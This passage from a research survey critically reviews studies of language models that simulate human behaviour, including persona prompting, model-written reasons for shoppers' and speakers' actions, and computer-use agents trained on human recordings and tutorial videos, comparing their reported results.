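Adding detail to a persona can make simulated people more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) described invented people to several models, starting with age and gender and then adding details such as education and decision-making style. In a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the average distance between the model's internal representations of these people fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as the personas became more detailed.

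Simulated behaviour showed a problem similar to the one in the internal distances, which don't measure choices. Groups that disagreed strongly in human surveys often gave similar answers when models simulated them. Predictions of whether marketing emails would get many clicks were right 70 per cent of the time with personas that gave only age and gender, and 59 per cent with detailed customer profiles. GPT-5.2 wrote the detailed profiles, so they may have described the wrong customers. This is a good reason not to pad personas with plausible details, but it doesn't show that accurate details about a real person do harm.

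In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They added real facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, to the start of each transcript. The effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The models could already read the person's earlier responses in the transcript, so the added facts probably gave them little new information.

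### How training an assistant weakens the imitation

Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which models predict people best. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions or reason its way to correct answers. Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions by the probability each gave to people's actual responses, using the same logarithmic loss as in behavioural cloning.

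The base model made better predictions in almost every comparison. On average, training to follow instructions worsened predictions by 0.11 standard deviations and training to reason by 0.14. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Newer assistants therefore won't necessarily imitate people better than GPT-4o did in the auction.

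Overconfidence may partly explain why assistants predict people worse than base models, but it can't be the whole explanation. Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people less often, and overconfidence alone wouldn't cause that. Suppose again that the clerk approves 70 per cent of refunds with blurred photographs. A model that gives approval a probability of 95 per cent has a worse average loss than one that gives it 70 per cent (0.93 against 0.61), but its most probable answer is right equally often. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb from human writing, and that training towards correct answers then overwrites them. The especially large losses on reasoning tasks fit this account but don't prove it.

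Feng and colleagues suspect that assistant training is a cause of their results, as does Chen, but neither study tested a base model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested one and found that added detail shrank the distances between personas by about 35 per cent in the base version of the large Qwen model and 59 per cent in the instruction-trained version.

Further training doesn't have to reduce a model's fidelity to human behaviour. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. The fourteen models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) started as base models and also learned from human choices. However, base models are harder to use as agents because they haven't learned to follow instructions.

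### What actions alone can't settle

People in the auction raised their prices when there were more bidders, and GPT-4o learned to do the same. But the record doesn't show why they did it. One seller may follow a rule of thumb that a bigger crowd means a higher price. Another may reason that with ten bidders, at least one will probably pay a high price. If both set the same prices for 60 rounds, no amount of such data can distinguish them. But if the experimenter announced that the extra bidders had almost no money, only the second seller would lower the price. An agent that had learned from their records would have to guess whether to lower it too.

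Recorded prices also don't show why a seller's prices vary. A price may jump because the last round went badly, because the seller is experimenting, or for no reason at all. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the human rounds before showing them to GPT-4o, the distance between its overall distribution and people's stayed at 0.05, and its entropy hardly changed. Either the order of the rounds contained little useful information, or GPT-4o didn't use it. Comparing overall distributions can't show which, because a seller who reacts to losses would score the same as one who picks the same prices at random.

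It's also unclear how much GPT-4o learned about the particular seller and how much about sellers in general. Researchers could test this without collecting any reasons, by giving the model a different participant's game and checking whether its predictions get worse. Feng and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

A parent's "Busy" is harder to interpret, because it could mean "ask me tomorrow" or "leave me alone". Later messages might show which, but a simulator has to write before it sees them. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the phone data, since their models can use only what appears on the screen. A researcher could ask people what they meant, as some studies of online shoppers do, but the answers may not be accurate.

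## Experiments that add the reasons behind people's actions

When a person's actions fit several explanations, as the auction sellers' prices did, recording the person's reasons can help identify the right one. But click logs rarely include reasons, and asking thousands of people for theirs is slow and expensive, so most researchers have had a language model write them. The generated reasons can improve an agent's predictions even if they differ from the people's actual reasons.

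### Synthesised reasons for Amazon shoppers

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict a shopper's next action on Amazon. The data covers 31,865 sessions and 230,965 actions by 3,526 customers. Each session starts with a search and ends with a purchase (4,432 sessions) or the customer closing the browser (27,433). At every step after the first, the model received a simplified text version of the page and the session so far, and had to predict the next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it had the right type of action, the exact button or field, and the right search words.

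The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 4.25 per cent when prompted, 16.67 per cent after fine-tuning on the customers' actions alone, and 17.26 per cent after fine-tuning on the actions with reasons attached. The actions therefore account for 12.42 percentage points of the gain and the reasons for 0.59.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the customers, wrote the reason for each action. It did so after seeing the page and what the customer did, with real think-aloud shopping sessions as examples. The prompt told Claude that customers who closed the browser hadn't found a product they wanted, so it would give that reason even for a customer who had left to answer the door.

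Lu and colleagues ran the comparison on six models. The purchase score in the table is an F1 score, which is high only if the model identifies most of the real purchases and produces few false positives.

| Model | Accuracy, actions only | Accuracy, with reasons | Purchase score, actions only | Purchase score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
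| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.53% | 11.88% | 22.88% | 28.52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.03% | 16.06% | 5.67% | 27.69% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.13% | 7.53% | 10.44% | 15.08% |

Adding reasons raised accuracy for four models and lowered it for two, with no obvious relation to model size. Some of this could be chance variation between training runs. The purchase score improved for all six models, which is more convincing. But a program that predicted a purchase at the end of every session would score about 24 per cent, assuming purchases were as common in the test as in the whole dataset, and several of the models score only slightly higher than that, or lower.

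The test may also overstate how much the reasons help. At test time, models trained with reasons received Claude's reasons for the shopper's earlier actions, while models trained on actions alone did not. These reasons would not exist for a live customer. Claude's prompt also seems to have contained the customer's whole session, so a reason for an early step could hint at a later one. For example, "I'm checking the reviews before I buy" suggests that the session ends in a purchase.

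Lu and colleagues conclude that models should learn why people act as well as what they do. Their results support the narrower claim that text linking the page to the action can help a model predict the action. They tested removing the reasons but not swapping them for another customer's, so the benefit could have come from the extra text rather than its content. They say the reasons aren't meant to reproduce anyone's thoughts, and they recommend real think-aloud data for uses such as simulated interviews.

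Fine-tuning taught the models some human habits. People searched an average of 2.82 times per session, over seven times as often as they used filters. Prompted models tended to keep their first search and filter the results, and they bought too often. After one customer searched for "tee conector", the customer and the fine-tuned Qwen each corrected the spelling and searched again, while Claude clicked on a product.

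### Reasons from the shoppers themselves

The shoppers in Wang and colleagues' OPERA dataset gave their own reasons by answering pop-up questions such as "Why did you decide to return to this page?" Their answers may therefore contain the errors that laboratory studies have found in people's explanations. After removing scrolling and other minor actions, Wang and colleagues had 5,856 actions and 207 reasons, or about one reason for every 28 actions.

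They then prompted four models, without fine-tuning, to predict 902 actions from 90 sessions by 15 people. Removing the shoppers' earlier reasons lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 21.51 to 21.28 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 10.75 to 10.08. It raised DeepSeek-R1's from 14.75 to 15.74 and Llama 3.3's from 8.31 to 8.76. The largest change was nine predictions out of 902. The condition without reasons may also have omitted the shopper's profile, but the results are just as mixed when neither condition includes it.

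These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that removing reasons consistently makes predictions worse. The clearest loss was in GPT-4.1's ability to tell clicking, typing and leaving apart. Its score, averaged equally over the three, fell from 48.78 to 34.93 per cent. But only 76 of the test actions were typing and 40 were leaving, so a few predictions could change that score a lot. If reasons were as rare in the test sessions as in the rest of the data, the 90 test sessions contained only about 35 of them. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if people had explained most of their actions.

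GPT-4.1's accuracy of 21.5 per cent also doesn't show that it predicts shoppers better than Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which scored 17.26 per cent, because the two studies calculated accuracy differently. Lu and colleagues calculated it for each session and averaged the results, whereas Wang and colleagues pooled all the actions. A model that gets one of two predictions right in a short session and none of 18 in a long one would score 25 per cent by the first method and 5 per cent by the second. The mix of actions also differed. Customers leaving made up about 12 per cent of all actions in Lu and colleagues' data but 4 per cent in Wang and colleagues' test. DeepSeek-R1, without fine-tuning, scored 11.86 per cent in Lu and colleagues' study and 14.75 per cent in Wang and colleagues'.

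Lu and colleagues' own rerun on OPERA allows a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the shoppers' actions gave 32.04 per cent, and adding reasons raised this to 35.14, a larger gain than Lu and colleagues found on their own data. The shoppers had given few reasons, and Lu and colleagues list a test on authentic reasons as future work, so a model presumably wrote these reasons too.

### Rewarding a match with the shopper

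Fine-tuning on Claude's reasons teaches a model to imitate Claude's explanations as well as the customer's actions. Reinforcement learning can let the model write its own reasons. In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Amazon sessions with reasons written by Claude. They then rewarded the model for choosing the right type of action, with a larger reward if it also chose the right button or search text. They added a small reward for confidence in its reason, whether or not the reason was true. They measured confidence by how far the model's probabilities for each next word were from equal across all words.

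Exact matches rose from 16.76 per cent after fine-tuning to 27.72 per cent. The improvement was very uneven:

| Shopper's action | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 4.93% | 7.39% |
| Typed a search | 3.84% | 7.53% |
| Left | 49.80% | 81.84% |

These figures imply that about 27 per cent of the test actions were exits, and that better prediction of exits produced about four-fifths of the gain. An agent that always left would score about 27 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues' smallest model reached 27.72 per cent mostly by predicting exits. The larger model learned more than to predict exits, since it got more clicks and searches right, but its main score is a poor measure of how well it imitates shoppers.

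When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward for confident reasons, exact matches fell by only 0.8 points, and the model became slightly better at distinguishing types of action. The model still wrote a reason each time, so this doesn't show how it would perform without them. *Customer-R1* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to simulate online shoppers, but aims to imitate particular individuals.

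### Thirst and orange juice

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of someone ordering orange juice in a café to show what is wrong with many synthesised reasons. A model prompted to explain the order might generate "I was feeling thirsty," which fits the order but would fit a glass of water at least as well. "I like orange juice" explains why the person chose that drink over the others. A model that is given the order in advance can easily generate the first reason, even though thirst alone wouldn't lead someone to choose orange juice.

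If there are only a few possible actions, researchers can avoid this problem by hiding the answer from the model. *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. For yes-or-no actions, such as whether a user would like a video, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned several times from the user's history to a prediction, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. The reasoning had to cover set topics, including the user's background, their current mood and tiredness, and whether the choice looked deliberate or random. For customer-service messages, the model was very unlikely to guess correctly, so the researchers had to show it the real message, which brings the problem back.

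They then trained Qwen3-8B on 9,881 examples from 200 users and tested it on other users. The scores, out of 100, combine predictions of yes-or-no actions, viewing times and messages.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.82 |
| Users' actions only | 31.62 |
| Free-form reasons | 34.34 |
| Reasons by Lu and colleagues' method | 37.85 |
| Structured reasons, unfiltered | 37.44 |
| Structured reasons, filtered | 41.40 |

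Here the reasons mattered much more than the actions, the reverse of the result for Qwen2.5-7B on Amazon. The smaller training set may be one cause, since the theory of imitation predicts that reasons help most when traces are few. The filter also removed cases in which the teacher model couldn't predict the user's action. Those cases might have taught an action-only model the most, so the table probably understates the value of the actions.

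Asking the untrained Qwen3-8B to reason before it answered made almost no difference (30.77 against 30.82), so extra computation can't explain the gain by itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the effects of the structure and the filter, and that the reasoning isn't direct evidence of what users thought.

### Rebuilding the action from the reason

Hiding the answer doesn't work for conversation, because a model could guess for a very long time without producing what the person said. Recon lets the model see the answer but then checks whether its reason leads back there:

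1. A model reads the conversation and the person's actual reply, and writes four candidate reasons for the reply. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the reply in the reason.
2. For each candidate, a model that sees only the conversation and the reason writes the reply it would expect.
3. A judge model compares the four reconstructed replies with the real one for style, intent and values.
4. The candidate that produced the closest reply goes into the record.

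In the café, the second model might order water if the reason it is given is "I was feeling thirsty". If the reason is "I like orange juice", it orders the juice, so Recon keeps that reason.

Zhu and colleagues tested Recon on eight people: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. A model predicted each person's next remark with similar past exchanges in its prompt, each with a reason attached. The reasons were either selected by Recon or written by a model that was given the reply and produced one reason per exchange. Excluding ties, the judge chose the predictions made with Recon's reasons 54.7 per cent of the time when Qwen3-8B wrote both the reasons and the predictions, and 53.5 per cent when GPT-5-mini did.

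Those are small advantages, about 55 wins to 45 losses. The same Gemini model selected the reasons and judged the predictions, which could favour Recon. With a judge from another model family, Recon's win rate for Qwen3-8B was 52.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 50.4 to 53.9). Two people who didn't know which prediction was which gave Recon an average win rate of 60.7 per cent on a sample of 100 pairs. The advantage is probably real, but this comparison is with other synthesised reasons, so it doesn't show that either kind is better than giving the model the past exchanges alone.

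The selected reasons seem to contain some information about the individual. For the Supreme Court justices, Recon won 61.3 per cent of comparisons when the examples came from the justice whose remark the model was predicting, and 49.0 per cent when they came from someone else.

Zhu and colleagues also used the reconstruction as a reward. They trained the model that writes the reasons but not the model that turns a reason into a reply, so the first model could increase its reward only by writing reasons that the second could use. They tried this on Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in which members of parliament question the prime minister.

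| Model writing the reasons | Win rate with selection from four | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 52.6% |

The 70.0 per cent result is impressive, but it is the best of four from a single setting, and training eliminated Qwen3-8B's advantage. In one example of successful training, the model learned to explain the prime minister's reply as motivated by a wish to attack the opposition, whereas the ordinary method had described the reply as defensive.

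For comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write a reason and a reply together, and rewarded it only when the reply matched the real one. When they attached this model's reasons to the past exchanges, the resulting predictions won 38.4 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary method. The model could earn its reward through better replies even if its reasons weren't informative to anyone else. The 38.4 per cent measures how useful the reasons are as examples in a prompt, not how good the trained model's own replies were.

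### Why the selected reason may still be wrong

Zhu and colleagues state that a successful reconstruction doesn't prove that Recon found the person's true reason. The candidates are all rationalisations by a model, and the true reason may not be among them. Suppose the customer ordered orange juice because a friend had just praised it. The order can be reconstructed equally well from "I like orange juice", so Recon could select that reason, and an agent would then wrongly expect the customer to order juice when alone.

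Recon can also reject a true reason. Suppose the customer was just thirsty and named the first drink on the menu. Thirst is the true reason, but it doesn't predict orange juice, so the method selects a more specific reason that is less true. An agent that learns from such records may treat people's casual choices as firm preferences.

Even a true reason can do harm if it cites a fact the agent can't see. For example, "The depot must have rung" would predict very well that the refund clerk leaves the photographs unopened, so Recon could keep it. An agent that learned to write this reason might then act as if the depot had rung when it hadn't.

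### Reasons for experts that never explain themselves

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, apply a similar idea to expert systems that choose good actions but give no reasons, such as programs that play poker. A language model, the student, invents reasons for the expert's action. The method scores each reason by how much it raises the student's own probability of taking that action:

Δ = log p(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log p(*y* | *x*)

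Here *x* is the situation, *y* the expert's action and *z* the candidate reason. Suppose the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.2 without the candidate and 0.5 with it. Then Δ = log 0.5 − log 0.2 = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 (natural log). A candidate that lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 would score −0.69. Raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 is also an increase of 0.3 but scores only 0.41, so the highest scores go to reasons for actions that had a low probability without them.

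To estimate p(*y* | *x*), the student reasons about the situation four times without being told the expert's action, and the method averages the resulting probabilities. A candidate reason therefore gets a positive score only if it improves on the student's ordinary reasoning. In each of three rounds, the student sees a rough description of the expert's play, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight candidates. The method keeps at most two with positive scores and fine-tunes the student to write the reason and then the expert's action probabilities.

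The score comes from treating the reason as a hidden variable between situation and action, as in the theory of imitation. In the full calculation, a candidate's weight is proportional to

e^Δ × p(*z* | *x*) / q(*z* | *x*, *y*)

where q is the probability that the student writes this reason when told the action. The fraction is small for a reason that the student would hardly ever think of without knowing the answer. Suppose two candidates both have a Δ of 0.92, so that e^Δ is 2.5, but the fraction is 0.5 for one and 0.01 for the other. Their full weights are 1.25 and 0.025. Yang, Shi and colleagues drop the fraction and rank candidates by Δ alone, on the grounds that Δ is the part that measures whether a reason helps the decision. The two candidates then tie, although the second is mostly hindsight.

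The experiments used software instead of people as experts. Solver programs calculated near-optimal play for Liar's Dice and four versions of Leduc Hold'em, a simplified poker. For Flop Hold'em, a much larger poker game, the expert was a neural network. For a simulated block-stacking task, the expert data were successful attempts by leading language models. The student model, Qwen3-8B, first trained on reasons written by a leading model.

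The table shows results in situations that were not in the training data. For poker, it gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's move probabilities, where lower is better. Under "forward reasoning", the student reasoned without knowing the expert's action, then trained on the attempts that came closest to that action.

| Training | Leduc Hold'em with new card ranks | New situations in Flop Hold'em | Blocks placed correctly in new tasks |
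|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on reasons only | 2.462 | 0.0321 | 48.2% |
| Expert's actions only | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 39.8% |
| Forward reasoning | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 43.6% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 57.8% |

LeAct also won chips from both other trained players in Flop Hold'em. In the smallest poker game, which has 4,032 possible situations, copying the actions was enough because the student could largely memorise the right play. This agrees with the prediction that reasons add little when the record already covers the situations an agent will meet. The reported figures are for the best of the three rounds, which probably inflates them a little.

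When Yang, Shi and colleagues picked reasons at random instead of by Δ, the student played worse. The student also needed the expert's actions. In one Leduc game, LeAct's losses against a perfect opponent rose from 0.16 to 1.06 when the student trained on its own actions instead of the expert's. The block-stacking result is weaker evidence for Δ, because the method there didn't use it and instead rewarded reasons that led to a matching action.

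Poker solvers are in some ways ideal experts for this method. A solver's strategy depends only on the cards and bets the player can see, so the student has everything it needs to reconstruct a sensible reason. The solver also plays nearly perfectly, so imitating it is almost the same as succeeding at the task. A refund clerk, by contrast, may act from habit or on a phone call that isn't in the record. A high Δ isn't enough to tell whether a reason was the clerk's motive or just a good argument for the same decision. If the aim is only to get refunds right, the good argument may be more useful.

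### Modelling a user's state of mind

Some researchers ask the model to work out a person's attitudes and feelings before it predicts what they will write. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that copying people's responses teaches a model their style more than their views. A model trained on someone who likes emojis may learn to use emojis but miss the person's sarcasm about politicians.

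The training covers six aspects of a user's state: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. In some exercises, the model describes one of these for a particular user and situation, for example "empathy towards victims". A judge model, GPT-5-mini, compares several descriptions with what the user wrote and scores how well each fits. In other exercises, the model reasons about the user's state and writes a full response, which the judge also scores. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce descriptions and responses like those that scored well.

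The full dataset contains 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews, Reddit posts and business emails. The researchers trained the models on one part and tested them on another. A different judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored how well each prediction matched the points and attitudes in the real response. HumanLM, trained from Qwen3-8B, beat the best alternative by 16.3 per cent on average. That is a gain of only about two points because the scores were very low, with the untrained model getting about 10 out of 100.

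Models fine-tuned to copy the responses did worst, even when GPT-5-mini had supplied reasons to go with them. They imitated people's tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite side. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models easily beat prompted ones. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues required an exact match with a click or a search, which rewards copying, while the judge in HumanLM looked for the same opinion in any words.

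Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to write their own response to a Reddit post and then rate three simulated ones. Participants rated HumanLM's response as the most similar to their own in 41.4 per cent of cases, compared with 30.6 per cent for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9 per cent for a model rewarded only for its final response. Both differences in the similarity ratings were statistically significant. Rewarding descriptions of users' states therefore seems to have helped more than rewarding the response alone.

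This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' poor result from rewarding only the match, because their version left out the rewards for describing the user's state, and they tested its reasons as examples for another model. It also doesn't show that HumanLM's descriptions are true, because the judge inferred each person's state from the same words the model was learning to predict, and someone can write an angry comment without being angry. The 111 participants could have said whether the emotions and values in the model's reasoning were theirs, but they rated only the finished responses.

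## Experiments with human demonstrations for computer-use and robot agents

Researchers judge most computer-use and robot agents by task success, not by how closely they match the people in the recordings. In the desktop experiments, people performed the recorded actions and a language model usually wrote the reasons for them. In the robot experiments, most of the demonstrators were software.

Most of the desktop experiments use OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux computer in which a script checks each result, or WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. The experiments date mainly from 2025, and several trained models that could barely use a computer beforehand. The far more capable models of late 2026 may gain much less from the same recordings.

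### Turning a person's session into a reasoned trace

For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 634 students, crowd workers and annotation-company staff to record tasks on their own computers. The participants chose from about 200 popular applications and websites, and the researchers kept 22,625 tasks. The participants were mostly performing for a recording rather than doing their own work.

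The software logged the screen, mouse and keyboard, which typically produced thousands of events per task. A program merged these events into a few meaningful actions. It joined key presses into typed text, for example, and discarded most mouse movements. The finished recordings average 18.6 steps.

Each step also needs a screenshot of what the person saw before acting. For a click, the program uses a frame from before the mouse started moving. In a later frame, the pointer might already be on the correct button, and a model could learn to rely on the pointer's position, as the driving network relied on the brake light.

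Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the reasons, in three roles:

1. A reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action and judges whether the action was correct, wrong or unnecessary.
2. A generator sees the goal, the history, the screenshots and the person's action. It writes an observation of the screen, a thought and a short description of the action.
3. A summariser rewrites the person's goal more precisely and grades the recording.

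The researchers deliberately kept recordings that contained mistakes. If someone opens the wrong menu and then closes it, training skips the first action, but the reason for the second can describe the mistake and explain the correction. The agent therefore learns from examples of recovery, which flawless recordings wouldn't contain.

### What the reasons added

An agent fine-tuned on about 27,000 recordings without reasons completed only 4.4 per cent of OSWorld tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a similar number of recordings with the full method, which included reasons, completed 18.5 per cent. The full method also gave the agent a better view of its history and mixed in other training data, so the reasons may explain only part of the difference.

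A more controlled comparison used about 17,000 recordings with model-written reasons in two styles. The agent completed 11.5 per cent of tasks after training on short reasons and 15.3 per cent after training on longer, reflective ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that reflection helps the agent correct its own mistakes. The gain of 3.8 points, or about 14 tasks, is only slightly larger than the 3.1-point spread among three repeated tests of a similar agent, so the comparison needs repeating.

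They also varied what the trained agent wrote before acting. It scored 18.5 per cent when it wrote a thought, 17.6 when it described the screen first, and 16.9 when it went straight to a short description of the action. These differences are too small to rank the formats reliably, but they suggest that much of the benefit of training didn't depend on extra reasoning at test time.

The mix of formats in training seems to have mattered more. An agent trained only on thoughts followed by actions scored 13.1 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for one also trained on some examples with less text and some with more. These tests used the participants' actions but not their own reasons, so they do not compare human with model reasoning, as researchers have done in mathematics.

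### Matching the recording and finishing the task

Wang and colleagues also tested how often models chose a correct next action in 100 held-out recordings. They accepted several valid actions at each step, which makes this test fairer than requiring an exact match with one person's action. The table compares the results with the models' success on an updated version of OSWorld.

| Model | Correct steps in recordings | OSWorld tasks completed |
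|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 34.8% |

A model can get two-thirds of recorded steps right and still finish almost no tasks. The theory of accumulating errors predicts this, although the recordings came from Windows and Mac computers and the OSWorld tasks run on Linux. OpenCUA-7B matched the recordings better than OpenAI's agent, probably because it had trained on similar recordings, but it completed fewer tasks. Step-by-step agreement is a quick way to spot large differences between agents, but it can rank two similarly capable agents in the wrong order.

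The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 61.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenCUA-72B also trained on 8,000 runs in which other models operated the computer, so its score doesn't measure the effect of human recordings alone.

### A person's path with a stronger model's choices

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with only 312 recordings, which two people made on their own Windows computers in a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thought for each human action. It then proposed nine alternative decisions for each recorded screen, each with its own thought. Nobody carried out these alternatives to check whether they worked.

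The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the human and alternative decisions together and called the result PC Agent-E. They tested it on 141 tasks from a corrected version of WindowsAgentArena.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings with Claude's thoughts | 17.2% |
| 3,120 attempts by Claude at the same tasks | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings and 2,808 attempts by Claude | 26.9% |
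| 312 human recordings with thoughts and nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |

Training on the human actions and the thoughts added to them raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, or about three tasks. Adding Claude's alternatives raised it by another 18.8 points. He and colleagues didn't train a version on the human actions alone, so the experiment can't show whether the thoughts helped.

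The people's main contribution was probably the sequence of screens they reached. Claude's decisions were much more useful on those screens than in its own attempts, and adding the human recordings to Claude's attempts hardly helped. Someone who completes a task passes through a series of useful situations, and Claude can suggest what to do in each. This reverses DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the agent reaches.

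When Claude works alone, an early mistake can spoil the rest of its attempt. He et al. trained on all 3,120 of Claude's attempts, including any that failed, so training only on the successful ones might have closed some of the gap. Collecting them would still have taken longer, because Claude's attempts took about 900 hours on virtual machines, while the alternatives took three.

PC Agent-E also did slightly better than Claude itself, which completed 32.6 per cent of the tasks, but the difference was only about five tasks. In 50 cases where training had turned a failure into a success, He and colleagues found that the agent mostly planned better and checked its work more. They saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of the software or its accuracy at clicking.

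The recordings also included few long tasks, as more than 90 per cent had no more than 15 steps. PC Agent-E's success rate fell from 36.0 to 31.4 per cent when its limit was raised from 30 steps to 50. It often failed to detect that it had finished, then carried on and undid its own work. The model also did worse with more steps before it was trained on the recordings, so their short length can't be the only cause.

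On 30 impossible OSWorld tasks, where the agent should report failure, training lowered the score from 86.7 to 63.3 per cent. He and colleagues point out that a weak agent can do well on such tasks by giving up easily. Still, an agent that learns only from completed tasks gets little practice at recognising when to stop.

### Recovering actions from videos

People have already posted far more demonstrations online than researchers could pay for. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, used 53,125 YouTube tutorials for 69 applications. The videos show people using the software but don't record their clicks and keystrokes. As in the Minecraft experiment, the researchers trained a model to infer each action from the screens before and after it.

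The labelling model learned from about 600,000 steps that an automated browser took on websites. It got both the action and its details right in 91.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 72.3 per cent for an earlier labelling method, TongUI. The test cases also came from the automated browser, so the model may make more mistakes on videos of people using desktop software. The researchers labelled the same tutorials with both methods and compared the agents trained on each set of labels.

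| Agent and benchmark | No video training | TongUI's labels | *Watch and Learn*'s labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

The less accurate labels helped the general-purpose Qwen model, which could hardly use a computer, but harmed UI-TARS, which was already trained to use one. TongUI used UI-TARS to label the videos, so UI-TARS was learning from its own wrong guesses. A company that reconstructs its staff's actions from screen recordings could have the same problem if its agent is already competent.

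These agents improved after fine-tuning on screens and actions with no reasons attached, so the 4.4 per cent result in OpenCUA isn't a general limit on action-only traces.

In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) filmed human experts and logged every click and keystroke, so they didn't have to guess the actions from the video. They collected about 55 hours of video covering 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications, an average of 20 seconds per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can then add the reasons for each step, averaging nearly 500 words per step. The video also preserves mouse movements between clicks, which most datasets discard. They leave to future work whether agents learn more from continuous video than from screenshots.

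In a test of OpenCUA-32B using the recordings, a person checked 576 of its predicted steps and found the right kind of action in 85.9 per cent of them. But when the action needed a location on the screen, the model chose the right place only 52.4 per cent of the time. Longer reasons might do little to fix this, since PC Agent-E's training improved its planning but not its clicking. Accurate records of where experts click may be more useful.

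### Which demonstration to put in the prompt

Song and colleagues also used the tutorials as in-context demonstrations. For each task, they found relevant videos, converted them into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a reason for each step. OpenAI's o3 completed 21.8 per cent of OSWorld tasks without a demonstration. Screenshots from the videos made no difference. Adding the actions raised success to 23.0 per cent, and adding the reasons raised it to 24.3 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with the actions and again with the reasons.

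Each of o3's gains is only four or five tasks, but the three models' results agree, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers didn't test plausible reasons from the wrong video, so the gain from reasons could have come from the extra text. With randomly chosen videos, o3 again scored 21.8 per cent, so irrelevant demonstrations didn't harm it and a longer prompt isn't always a problem.

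Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, argue that an agent usually needs only a short part of a tutorial at any moment. Their system splits people's YouTube videos into short segments, and a model labels the actions and describes each segment's aim. Before each action, the agent shortlists segments by aim, inspects the shortlist more closely, and puts at most one segment in its prompt. It keeps that segment for the next step if it is still relevant, to avoid repeatedly switching plans.

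The table shows the results for the 211 OSWorld tasks with at least one relevant video. The agent used GPT-5 mini.

| Help in the prompt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Written tutorials found online | 44.0% |
| What the videos' presenters said | 46.7% |
| One whole video | 45.8% |
| Selected segments from one video | 46.9% |
| Selected segments from all videos | 50.3% |
| Selected segments from all videos, without screenshots | 45.6% |

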